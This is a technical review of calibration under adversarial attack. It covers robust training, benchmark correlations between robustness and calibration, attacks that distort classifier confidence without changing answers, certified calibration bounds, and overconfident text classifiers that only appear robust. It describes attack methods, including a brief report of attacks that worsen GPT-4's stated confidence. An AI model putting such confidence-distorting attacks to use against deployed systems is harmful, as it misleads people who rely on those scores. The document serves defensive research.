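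Measuring calibration on attacked images would test the explanation. If a network has learned a confidence suited to attacked images, it should be better calibrated on them than on clean ones, at least for the attack used in training. The reported average calibration error of robust networks is instead higher under PGD (0.27) than on clean images (0.19), but these figures come from the table whose calculation is in doubt.

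Croce and colleagues recommended building calibration into robust training, because rescaling confidence after training did not fully fix it. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, an earlier method, does not achieve this on clean images. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) still describe robustness and reliable uncertainty as a trade-off, and propose evidential adversarial training to improve it. Their network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With three classes, the parameters (2, 1, 1) and (20, 10, 10) both give average probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set represents ten times as much evidence. One part of the loss rewards accuracy and reliable uncertainty on clean images, and another makes the parameters for an attacked image match those for the clean one. Sournac and colleagues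 report a better trade-off than earlier adversarial training methods. Matching the parameters should keep confidence steady under attack, but it cannot make that confidence correct if the attack still changes the answer.

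## Whether robustness ranks network architectures by calibration

Adversarially trained networks differ from ordinary ones in both training and robustness, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of either. Another approach is to train many architectures the same way and check whether the more robust ones are also better calibrated. Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this on a large scale in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* to test whether robustness could serve as a measure of calibration.

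### From 117,702 networks to one comparison

The networks come from NATS-Bench, a public collection for research on neural architecture search (the automated design of networks). It has a separately trained copy of each design for each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet with 120 classes and images of only 16 by 16 pixels. The headline figure of 117,702 counts these copies:

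3 × 6,466 + 3 × 32,768 = 117,702

The 6,466 designs differ in topology. Each network repeats a small block with six connections, and each connection performs one of five operations, such as a convolution or an average over neighbouring pixels. That allows 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but many are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct designs. The 32,768 size variants all use the same block and differ in layer width.

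The robustness comparison covers only the topologies. The robustness scores come from a 2023 dataset by Jung, Lukasik and Keuper that records how these topologies perform on attacked and corrupted images. The main result is for CIFAR-10, and an appendix gives results for the other two datasets.

Even the number of topologies is uncertain. The main chart ranks more than 14,000 networks by accuracy, over twice the number of distinct designs, so it probably includes all 15,625 combinations. "The 1,000 most accurate models" may therefore be only a few hundred different designs.

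### Kendall rank correlation

Tao and colleagues compare rankings with Kendall's coefficient τ, which looks at every pair of networks and asks whether two measures put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

It ranges from −1 to 1. Take four invented networks:

| Network | Accuracy under attack | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4.0% |
| B | 55% | 4.5% |
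| C | 50% | 5.5% |
| D | 45% | 5.0% |

In one of the six pairs of networks, C has both higher accuracy under attack and a higher ECE than D. In the other five pairs, the more robust network has the lower ECE, so τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. Because a lower ECE means better calibration, the negative τ means that the more robust networks tend to be better calibrated. Ranking the networks from worst to best calibrated, instead of by ECE, would give τ = +0.67.

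When there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a coefficient of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the same order. The coefficient does not depend on the size of the differences, so two networks whose ECEs differ by 0.01 percentage points count as much as two whose ECEs differ by five points.

### Strong at the top, weaker below

These coefficients are with ECE on CIFAR-10, before temperature scaling. The attack budget is apparently 1/255 (the charts label it only as 1.0), an eighth of the usual RobustBench budget. Networks trained without a defence keep little accuracy at larger budgets. Square Attack is the gradient-free attack that Grabinski and colleagues call Squares.

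| Measure | Top 1,000 by accuracy | Top 5,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 0.49 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy with shot noise | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy with glass blur | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy with snow | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.09 |

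Among the 1,000 most accurate networks, every robustness measure has a correlation with ECE between 0.43 and 0.54. Tao and colleagues call these correlations strong but note that plain accuracy correlates with ECE about as strongly. They also report that most of the correlations disappear when less accurate networks are included, such as in the top 4,000, while accuracy under PGD remains highly correlated with ECE.

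The appendix only partly supports that summary. In the top 5,000 networks, the correlation with accuracy vanishes, but the correlations for shot noise and glass blur are still higher than the one for PGD. Across all networks, PGD has a coefficient of 0.27, so it orders about 64% of pairs the same way as ECE, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The direction is unclear

All the coefficients for the top 1,000 are positive. Read literally, this means more robust networks have a higher ECE and so are worse calibrated. Yet Tao and colleagues write that among networks with over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher accuracy goes with better calibration. If the same holds in the top 1,000, the coefficient between accuracy and ECE should be negative, but it is +0.49. They may have ranked the networks from worst to best calibrated before computing the coefficient, but they don't say so.

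Widening the layers on the reduced ImageNet raised ECE from about 3% to 8%, which also fits the literal reading. Wider networks are usually more accurate, and the coefficient between accuracy and ECE on that dataset is +0.65 across all topologies. However, the width result comes from the size variants, so settling the matter would require recomputing a single coefficient from the original data.

Until someone does, the coefficients are better evidence of how closely the rankings match than of whether the relation is positive or negative. Reversing the ranking would flip the sign of every coefficient, so a difference in sign between two groups of networks still indicates that the relation has opposite directions in the two groups.

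A second calibration measure, which replaces the confidence groups in ECE with a smooth curve (kernel density estimation), adds to the doubt. Across all networks on CIFAR-10, it ranks calibration much as ECE does (τ = 0.86), but among the top 1,000 the two rankings are almost unrelated (−0.07). Among those networks, accuracy under PGD correlates with the kernel measure at −0.57 and with ECE at +0.50, so the two measures disagree about whether the more robust networks are better calibrated. ECE is probably the safer measure here, because a third measure, which like the kernel measure avoids groups, agrees with ECE at 0.87. Smoothing may work badly when nearly all the confidences are close to 1, but the paper does not test this.

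### Accuracy as a common cause

Accuracy could link robustness to calibration without either affecting the other. A network that makes fewer errors on clean images has more correct predictions that could survive an attack. It also has less room for overconfidence, because its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate. A more accurate architecture would then score well on both robustness and calibration.

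Chance adds to this, because if a network is overconfident throughout, its ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy. A lucky draw of test images that raises measured accuracy by 0.2 points therefore also lowers ECE by 0.2 points. At 94% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 0.24 points, which is not negligible among the best networks because their ECEs are so close. The average ECEs that Tao and colleagues report from automated searches for good CIFAR-10 designs all lie between 3.90% and 4.25%.

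The published coefficients allow a rough test. The partial version of Kendall's coefficient estimates the correlation between robustness (r) and ECE (e) with accuracy (a) held fixed:

(τᵣₑ − τᵣₐ τₑₐ) / √((1 − τᵣₐ²)(1 − τₑₐ²))

For the top 1,000 networks on CIFAR-10, this is (0.50 − 0.72 × 0.49)/0.605 = 0.24, about half the original 0.50. The last column of the table gives the results of the same formula for the other groups.

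| Dataset and networks | Accuracy and ECE | Accuracy and PGD | PGD and ECE | PGD and ECE, accuracy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, top 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10, all | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-100, top 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100, all | 0.53 | −0.36 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
| Reduced ImageNet, top 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Reduced ImageNet, all | 0.65 | −0.56 | −0.49 | −0.20 |

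The partial coefficient can be above zero even when accuracy is the only link between robustness and ECE. For the top CIFAR-10 networks, it would then be about 0.13 if accuracy, robustness and ECE followed a joint normal distribution. Accuracy may therefore explain most of the correlation on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet. It explains much less on CIFAR-100, where the partial coefficient is 0.61. Something else connects robustness and ECE among those networks, but the study does not identify it.

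The table also shows that the claim that accuracy under PGD stays correlated with ECE when weaker networks are added holds only on CIFAR-10. The coefficient falls from 0.70 to −0.14 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.43 to −0.49 on the reduced ImageNet. On the ImageNet data, robustness therefore goes with better calibration in one group of networks and worse calibration in the other, whichever way the rankings run.

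### The effect of selecting the best models

The correlation coefficient between accuracy and accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 is 0.09 across all networks, −0.22 in the top 5,000 and 0.72 in the top 1,000. Restricting a comparison to similar networks usually weakens a correlation, because noise makes up more of the remaining differences. The correlation is stronger here, so the relation must be different among the top networks.

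One possible reason is that a weak design often has few convolutions, and its output changes slowly as the input changes. An attack with a tiny budget then lowers its accuracy only slightly, though that accuracy was never high. The best designs include no such networks, and those among them that classify clean images better may also have larger margins. Comparing the operations in each network could test this guess.

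Tao and colleagues similarly suggest that an earlier finding, that larger networks are worse calibrated, may reflect survivorship bias, since researchers tend to ignore architectures that perform badly. The same bias could affect their own result for the top 1,000.

The top 1,000 networks are arguably the ones that matter, since nobody deploys the weak designs. Even for these, robust accuracy is useful as a substitute for ECE mainly when someone has already published robustness scores. Measuring it takes labelled images and an attack, while measuring ECE takes only the labelled images. Clean accuracy also orders the top CIFAR-10 networks by ECE almost as well as accuracy under PGD does (74.5% of pairs against 75%). On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD does clearly better, with 85% against 71.5%.

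Temperature scaling, the standard correction for miscalibration, makes the ranking even less useful. Across the topologies on CIFAR-10, ECE before scaling has almost no correlation with ECE after it (0.05 with 15 confidence groups). All the robustness comparisons use ECE before scaling, so they are little help in predicting which network will be best calibrated afterwards. After scaling, the ECE ranking also depends more on the number of confidence groups. Rankings with 15 and 100 groups correlate at only 0.45, compared with 0.94 before scaling.

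### Calibration rankings rarely carry over

A good predictor of calibration should work on more than one dataset, but an architecture's ECE rank depends on the dataset. Tao and colleagues found that ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 had little correlation with those on CIFAR-100, even though the two datasets contain similar photographs. Rankings on CIFAR-10 and the reduced ImageNet were uncorrelated overall and negatively correlated among the top 1,000 networks. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet rankings agreed somewhat better.

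This puts a limit on any single score for an architecture, whether it measures robustness or something else. Suppose a score orders 80% of pairs the same way as ECE on one dataset and 80% the same way as ECE on another. The two ECE rankings must then agree on at least 60% of pairs. In terms of Kendall's coefficient,

τ between the two ECE rankings ≥ τ₁ + τ₂ − 1

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the score's correlations with each ranking. If the two ECE rankings are uncorrelated, τ₁ and τ₂ cannot both exceed 0.5. Measuring robustness afresh on each dataset avoids this limit, and that is how the coefficients in the table arise. But a robustness score from CIFAR-10 cannot be a strong guide to calibration everywhere.

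The study also includes eleven vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their ECE rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 correlate at 0.53, and both correlate negatively with the ImageNet ranking (−0.38 and −0.27). With so few networks, chance typically produces coefficients of about 0.23 in either direction, so only the 0.53 stands out. The robustness comparison does not cover these transformers.

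### Two models with opposite relations

These correlations compare whole networks, so they can neither confirm nor refute the finding that a single network tends to be worse calibrated on easily attacked images. The example below shows how overconfident two invented models are on the easily attacked half of their images and on the other half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean adversarial distance, easy half | 0.1 | 0.2 |
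| Mean adversarial distance, hard half | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Gap, easy half | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gap, hard half | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean adversarial distance overall | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Mean gap overall | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In each model, the calibration gap is 0.10 smaller on images that are harder to attack. But model B, which is twice as hard to attack as model A, has an average gap three times as large.

One relation can hold without the other because the trend within a model depends on how its overconfidence varies from image to image, while the comparison between models depends on their average overconfidence. That average can shift for reasons unrelated to any particular image, such as the overall scale of the scores. If we lower every confidence by 0.05 in model A and by 0.15 in model B, each model becomes overconfident by 0.05 on its easy half and underconfident by 0.05 on its hard half. The difference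 between the models disappears, but within each model, confidence minus accuracy is still 0.10 higher on the easy half than on the hard half.

Training can also shift a network's average confidence. The NATS-Bench networks were trained normally, so their robustness varies with their design. Adversarial training usually lowers confidence throughout, so a correlation among normally trained networks may not hold for adversarially trained ones. Researchers would need an adversarial distance for every image in every network to test both relations together, but Tao and colleagues had only each network's overall accuracy under attack.

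## Attacks that change confidence but not the answer

Tao and colleagues compared calibration with robust accuracy, which falls only when an attack changes the answer. An attack can also change the model's confidence without changing its answer. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraudster who links his account to both honest and fraudulent users, which lowers a bank's fraud score for the account from 99% to 60%. The classifier still labels the account as fraud, but the score may now be too low for the bank to act automatically.

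In the constructed classifier, the input x = 0.3 lies 0.3 from the boundary, so an attacker who can move it by at most 0.2 cannot change the answer in either version. If confidence rises steeply with distance from the boundary, the attacker can move it from 0.95 to anything between 0.73 and 0.99. If confidence rises gradually, the range is only 0.52 to 0.62.

Confidence can be robust to attack and still be miscalibrated. If the classifier, which is right on 75% of inputs, reported a confidence of 0.99 for every input, no attack could change that confidence, but its ECE would be 0.24 with or without an attack.

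### Four ways to distort confidence

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, tested four attacks that all keep the predicted class:

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the predicted class towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, so the attacker needs the true labels.
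- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each image and moves the confidence towards it.

The attacks targeted a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and images of German traffic signs. The table gives ECE when the attacker sees only the network's outputs and may change each pixel value by a limited amount.

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | No attack | Under | Over | Maximum | Random |
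|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Transformer, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| Transformer, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

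Three of the attacks raised ECE to between 0.34 and 0.62 without changing accuracy. The overconfidence attack did little damage by this measure, because accurate networks have little room for overconfidence. It lowered ECE in four of the six cases, because those networks had been underconfident (the transformer on CIFAR-100 had an average confidence of 0.882) and the attack partly corrected this. It could still do harm, since confidence near 1 on every image can no longer be used to identify wrong answers.

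The maximum miscalibration attack has a much higher ceiling. With K classes and accuracy q, the worst case gives every right answer a confidence of 1/K and every wrong answer a confidence of 1:

ECE = q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For the ResNet on CIFAR-100 this is 0.991, well above the 0.606 that the attack reached. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of steps they allowed. Dang and colleagues note that the underconfidence attack is also limited because it only closes the gap between the top two classes. It can stop when each has a probability of 0.5, although with 100 classes the confidence could fall to 0.01. Their own attack targets networks that classify the nodes of a graph. It adds or removes links to push the probabilities of all classes towards equality.

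They also argue that more accurate models, and models with more classes, are more vulnerable. This fits the ceiling for an attack that only lowers confidence, q − 1/K, which rises with accuracy and the number of classes. A more accurate model has more room to become underconfident, but its confidence isn't necessarily easier to change.

Lowering confidence is also easier than raising it. For CIFAR-100 images where the ResNet's confidence was about 0.9, the attack needed 8.5 queries on average to lower it by 0.1 and 36.5 to raise it by the same amount. Part of the difference comes from softmax. With two classes, the gap between their scores has to change by 0.81 to lower confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, but by 2.40 to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99. In an example from *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025), a small change to a photograph of a Samoyed dog left the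 answer correct but reduced the confidence to 2.3%.

An attacker may not need access to the target network. When Obadinma and colleagues used the transformer's gradients to build underconfidence attacks and applied them to the ResNet, the ResNet's ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.196. These attacks on confidence can also be harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, one detector separated ordinary Square Attack images from clean ones perfectly, but scored 0.71 on the underconfidence version and 0.52 on the overconfidence version, where 0.5 is chance. The detector still scored 0.94 against overconfidence attacks that used gradients.

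Language models that state their confidence in words are also vulnerable. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks on GPT-4 raised ECE in most cases.

### How the defences fared

Obadinma and colleagues tried a range of defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. The table shows some of their results on CIFAR-100. All rows are for ResNet-50 except the last, which is for a wide residual network from RobustBench.

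| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on calibration attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| Adversarial training, RobustBench | 0.622 | 0.190 | 0.209 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection against the attacks. It uses a single temperature fitted to clean images, which cannot undo changes that lower some confidences and raise others. Adversarial training reduced the rise in ECE from 0.55 to 0.40 but lowered accuracy by nine points. Training on the calibration attacks themselves protected calibration less than ordinary adversarial training did, but it also reduced accuracy less. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial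 Attack* proposes a similar method, using images that the model still classifies correctly but with low confidence.

The attack raised the RobustBench network's ECE by only 0.019, to a value slightly lower than in any other row. But before the attack, its ECE was already more than three times that of the undefended ResNet. The ECE of two other networks from the leaderboard rose from 0.137 to 0.248 and from 0.185 to 0.214. Obadinma and colleagues consider all three networks unsuitable for tasks that depend on calibration.

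Compression scaling, which they designed for these attacks, is applied after training and moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range. By their count, it had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of six settings. This approach has a limit, however, because a low ECE under attack can come from discarding information. Like the constructed classifier that always reports 0.75, a network that reported its overall accuracy of 0.88 for every image would have an ECE of zero, even under an attack that keeps the answers, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

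The Brier score penalizes this loss. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (correctᵢ − confidenceᵢ)²

This version uses only the probability of the predicted class. Outputting 0.88 every time gives a score of 0.106. A network with the same accuracy that output 0.99 when right and 0.20 when wrong would score 0.005, even though its ECE would be above zero.

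### A small rise from a high starting point

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks under four similar attacks. Each attack raises or lowers the probability of either the true or the predicted class, and stops before the answer changes. The table gives ECE in percent, computed with groups of equal size, for attack budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

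| Attack | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.06 | 20.69 | 3.70 | 9.03 |
| Raise true class | 2.49 | 21.84 | 1.06 | 7.36 |
| Lower true class | 18.79 | 23.51 | 47.23 | 11.62 |
| Raise predicted class | 5.19 | 11.92 | 23.72 | 0.91 |
| Lower predicted class | 11.87 | 25.59 | 25.17 | 13.54 |

On CIFAR-10, the worst attack raised the ECE of the adversarially trained network by 4.9 points and that of the standard network by 15.7. But the adversarially trained network was worse calibrated on clean images (20.69%) than the standard network was under any of the attacks (at most 18.79%), so even an engineer who expected such attacks would have no reason to prefer it for its calibration. On ImageNet, an engineer who expected these attacks would prefer adversarial training, which kept ECE below 14% while the standard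 network reached 47%. However, the adversarially trained network had a higher ECE on clean images, at 9.03% compared with 3.70%.

Emde and colleagues cite Grabinski and colleagues as evidence that robust models are better calibrated, but neither of Emde and colleagues' own pairs shows this on clean images. Raising the probability of the predicted class considerably improved the calibration of both adversarially trained networks, which suggests that they had been underconfident.

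A short calculation makes the limits of robust confidence exact. Suppose that no permitted change can flip an answer or move any confidence by more than κ. Average confidence then moves by at most κ. The squared error of one prediction changes by

|confidence after − confidence before| × |2 × correct − confidence after − confidence before| ≤ 2κ

so the Brier score rises by at most 2κ. Both limits are on the change from the clean value, and the clean value can be as bad as it likes.

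ECE also changes by at most κ if every prediction stays in its confidence group. When predictions move to other groups, errors that had cancelled within a group may no longer cancel, and ECE can jump, as it does for the constructed classifier.

### Bounding the worst case

An attack may not find the worst possible damage. On ImageNet, an attack that lowered confidence in the true class gave the standard network an ECE of 47.23% at a budget of 2/255 but 46.92% at 3/255. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so the search at 3/255 must have missed more damaging changes. Emde and colleagues therefore propose certified calibration, which looks for the worst calibration possible when an attacker may change each image by up to a straight-line distance R.

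They begin with a guaranteed interval for each confidence. To get it they use randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages the network's probabilities over the copies. An average of this kind cannot change abruptly when the image moves a little. If z is the averaged confidence and σ the size of the noise, the confidence after any permitted change lies between

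Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(z) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For z = 0.9 and R = 0.25, noise of size 0.5 gives the interval from 0.78 to 0.96, and noise of size 0.25 gives 0.61 to 0.99. (In practice the intervals are a little wider, because z is an estimate from a finite number of copies.) Smoothing also provides a guarantee that the class stays the same up to a certain distance. Images for which that distance is shorter than R drop out of the calculation.

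The remaining task is to find the values inside the intervals that give the worst score. Take a right answer with confidence 0.9, certified to stay within [0.7, 0.95], and a wrong answer with confidence 0.6, certified to stay within [0.55, 0.9]. The Brier score is (0.1² + 0.6²)/2 = 0.185. Each prediction adds its own squared error regardless of the other, so the worst case puts the right answer at the bottom of its interval and the wrong one at the top: (0.3² + 0.9²)/2 = 0.45. The same rule works for any number of predictions:

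worst Brier score = (1/N) × [ Σ over right answers (1 − lower limit)² + Σ over wrong answers (upper limit)² ]

ECE has no such rule, because the effect of moving one prediction depends on which others share its group. Here are the same two predictions with three groups of equal width, divided at 1/3 and 2/3.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.185 | 0.350 |
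| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.450 | 0.300 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.406 | 0.425 |
| 0.70 | 0.666 | 0.267 | 0.483 |

The confidence values that maximize the Brier score lower ECE below its starting value, because both predictions fall in the top group and their errors partly cancel. ECE is highest when the wrong answer's confidence stays just below the boundary at 2/3.

Finding the worst-case ECE over thousands of predictions means choosing both a group and a confidence for each one. This is a mixed-integer program, because the groups are whole-number choices and the confidences are continuous. Emde and colleagues solve it approximately by first letting a prediction belong partly to several groups and then gradually forcing it into one. Their solver found ECEs up to 0.2 higher than a simpler method that climbs a smoothed version of ECE, which would have badly understated the risk. But their solver can also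 miss the maximum, so its ECE result is an estimate of the worst case and could be too low. The Brier bound, by contrast, follows exactly from the intervals.

The bounds rise quickly with R. At R = 0.25, the worst-case Brier score of lightly smoothed networks was about double the clean score. For heavily smoothed networks it rose by less than half, but their clean scores were worse.

In 2026, *CalCErt* extended the idea to medical images without smoothing or retraining. Its bound for each confidence group is the sum of the gap on clean images, an allowance for sampling error, and R times the steepest confidence slope measured in the group. For vision transformers, the bound held in 90% to 99% of groups on data like that used to calculate it, but for a ResNet-18 on shifted data it held in as few as 23%.

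One reason for the failures is that the slope at an image does not limit the slope nearby. Another is that the sampling allowance, about 0.10 for a group of 200 images, covers chance variation in accuracy but not an attack that flips a third of the answers. The bounds are also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.6 away from the calibration error measured under attack.

### Training on the worst case

In adversarial calibration training, Emde and colleagues look for image changes that worsen the Brier score or ECE of a whole batch, rather than the usual loss, and then train the network to classify the altered images correctly. They did this for ten epochs on smoothed networks that had already been adversarially trained.

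The table gives the estimated worst-case ECE on CIFAR-10, in percent. Each figure is the lowest among networks whose certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with an answer that provably cannot change) was within three percentage points of the highest.

| Training | R = 0.05 | R = 0.20 | R = 0.50 | R = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 10.90 | 27.83 | 49.30 | 56.36 |
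| Ten more epochs of the same | 9.99 | 27.15 | 42.72 | 51.71 |
| Ten epochs against Brier attacks | 9.97 | 27.07 | 41.32 | 52.13 |
| Ten epochs against ECE attacks | 10.06 | 27.22 | 42.16 | 47.08 |

The fair comparison is with the second row. At R = 0.50, most of the apparent benefit comes from training for extra epochs, whichever attack is used. Training against ECE attacks has a clear advantage only at R = 1.00, where it accounts for about half of the total 9.3-point improvement. Even then, the worst-case ECE is 47%, and certified accuracy is only 35% to 38%. The method also helped at R = 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and on datasets of house numbers and clothing, but it gained only one or two points on ImageNet.

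Across all the networks Emde and colleagues trained or tested, those with higher certified accuracy had lower worst-case calibration error when the distance R was small, but higher error when R was large. They suggest, but did not test, that a big lead of the top class over the runner-up helps certified accuracy at large distances and can also make a network overconfident.

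## Miscalibrated text classifiers that only appear robust

Many attacks on text classifiers use the classifier's confidence to guide their search. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that extreme confidence can make this search fail. A classifier can then appear three times as robust even though none of its answers has changed.

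### Identical answers, different robustness scores

Raina and colleagues trained the language model DeBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It classified 88.96% of unaltered reviews correctly. They used temperature scaling to make one copy with extremely high confidence and another with almost none, and ran four standard attacks on each version. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug misspells them. The table gives accuracy under each attack, in percent.

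| Version | Mean confidence | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.08 | 31.39 | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Confidence raised | 99.98 | 37.71 | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Confidence lowered | 50.00007 | 31.21 | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |

Temperature scaling never changes a model's answer, so an edited review that fools the original also fools both copies, and each review has the same true adversarial distance in all three. The edits that TextFooler found for the original would also reduce the overconfident copy's accuracy to 17.82%. At least two thirds of the reviews on which that copy seemed to withstand TextFooler therefore have a known adversarial example.

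The effect also appears with other networks and datasets. In two similar networks, raising confidence increased accuracy under TextFooler from 17.01% to 53.63% (RoBERTa) and from 21.01% to 45.84% (BERT). For DeBERTa, accuracy rose from 31.63% to 84.79% on news articles sorted by topic and from 5.77% to 16.62% on tweets sorted by emotion.

### How the search loses its signal

TextFooler deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the classifier's confidence falls. It then works down the ranking, replacing each word with the synonym that lowers the confidence most, until the prediction changes or no words are left.

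Suppose a classifier labels a review negative, and the negative score exceeds the positive score by 4. Deleting "dull" reduces the gap to 2, while deleting "film" reduces it only to 3.9.

| Text | Lead | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| Without "dull" | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Without "film" | 3.9 | 0.980 | 1 |

At the normal temperature, "dull" is clearly the word to replace. At a temperature of 0.1, the leads become 40, 20 and 39. Computers usually store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which have no value between 0.99999994 and 1. Any lead above about 17 therefore gives a confidence of exactly 1, so the attack has no basis for choosing between the two words.

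With exact arithmetic, the attack would rank the words in the same order at every temperature, because with two classes the confidence always rises with the lead. But Raina and colleagues found that the word rankings for the original and the overconfident copy had an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean the same order. They attribute the low correlations to noise in the tiny changes of confidence, and the noise probably comes from rounding.

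The underconfident copy gives the attacks slightly more information. Its average confidence is 0.5000007, and about a dozen 32-bit floating-point numbers lie between that and 0.5. This may be why its apparent gain on film reviews was smaller.

Extreme confidence matters more here than calibration error. In the overconfident copy, average confidence exceeds accuracy by 11.0 points, compared with 8.1 in the original, yet accuracy under three of the attacks is about three times as high. A classifier that was right 99.98% of the time could report the same confidence, be well calibrated, and still give the attacks almost no signal. (The paper's own ECE figures do not fit its other results. It gives 48.82% for the original, but an ECE above about 22% is impossible for a classifier with this accuracy that is overconfident on average.)

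### Extreme confidence by accident

Training can produce the same effect unintentionally. Raina and colleagues first noticed it in a 2023 adversarial training method called Danskin's descent direction (DDi), which had shown promising results on images. A model trained with their text version of DDi had an average confidence of 99.97% and kept 56.54% accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

The cause was gradient normalization, which rescales the gradient to a fixed length before each weight update. Without it, the DDi model's average confidence was 96.98%. Adding it to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96% and accuracy under TextFooler from 17.82% to 47.22%. A likely reason is that gradients normally shrink when a network is confident and right, so easy examples gradually stop affecting the weights. When the gradient's length is fixed,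 easy examples keep pushing the scores apart.

### Recalibrating before the attack

To remove the effect, a tester can fit a temperature to a copy of the model on labelled examples and attack the copy. The tester then tries the altered texts on the original model, which predicts the same labels as the copy. The table shows accuracy under attack, in percent, with and without this procedure.

| Model | TextFooler | TextFooler, recalibrated | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, recalibrated |
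|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.82 | 17.80 | 20.11 | 20.05 |
| Confidence raised | 54.35 | 17.82 | 65.60 | 21.64 |
| Ordinary training, normalized gradients | 47.22 | 18.79 | 59.10 | 21.11 |
| DDi adversarial training | 56.54 | 18.36 | 66.73 | 22.89 |
| PGD adversarial training, normalized gradients | 58.02 | 17.73 | 67.02 | 25.74 |
| Confidence lowered | 20.98 | 21.89 | 32.18 | 31.52 |

Recalibrating the overconfident models removes nearly all of their apparent gain. DDi training keeps a gain over the original of only 0.5 points under TextFooler and 2.8 points under DeepWordBug. PGD training keeps a gain of 5.6 points under DeepWordBug but none under TextFooler.

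Recalibration does not lower every model's measured robustness. A model trained with PGD but without gradient normalization scored 26.05% under DeepWordBug before recalibration and 26.10% after. The original model's score also barely changed, so its ordinary overconfidence was not enough to disrupt the attacks.

Raina and colleagues also tested the DDi network on edits found for the original network, which was a much weaker check. The DDi network still classified 52.47% of the reviews correctly under TextFooler's edits, presumably because two separately trained networks have different decision boundaries.

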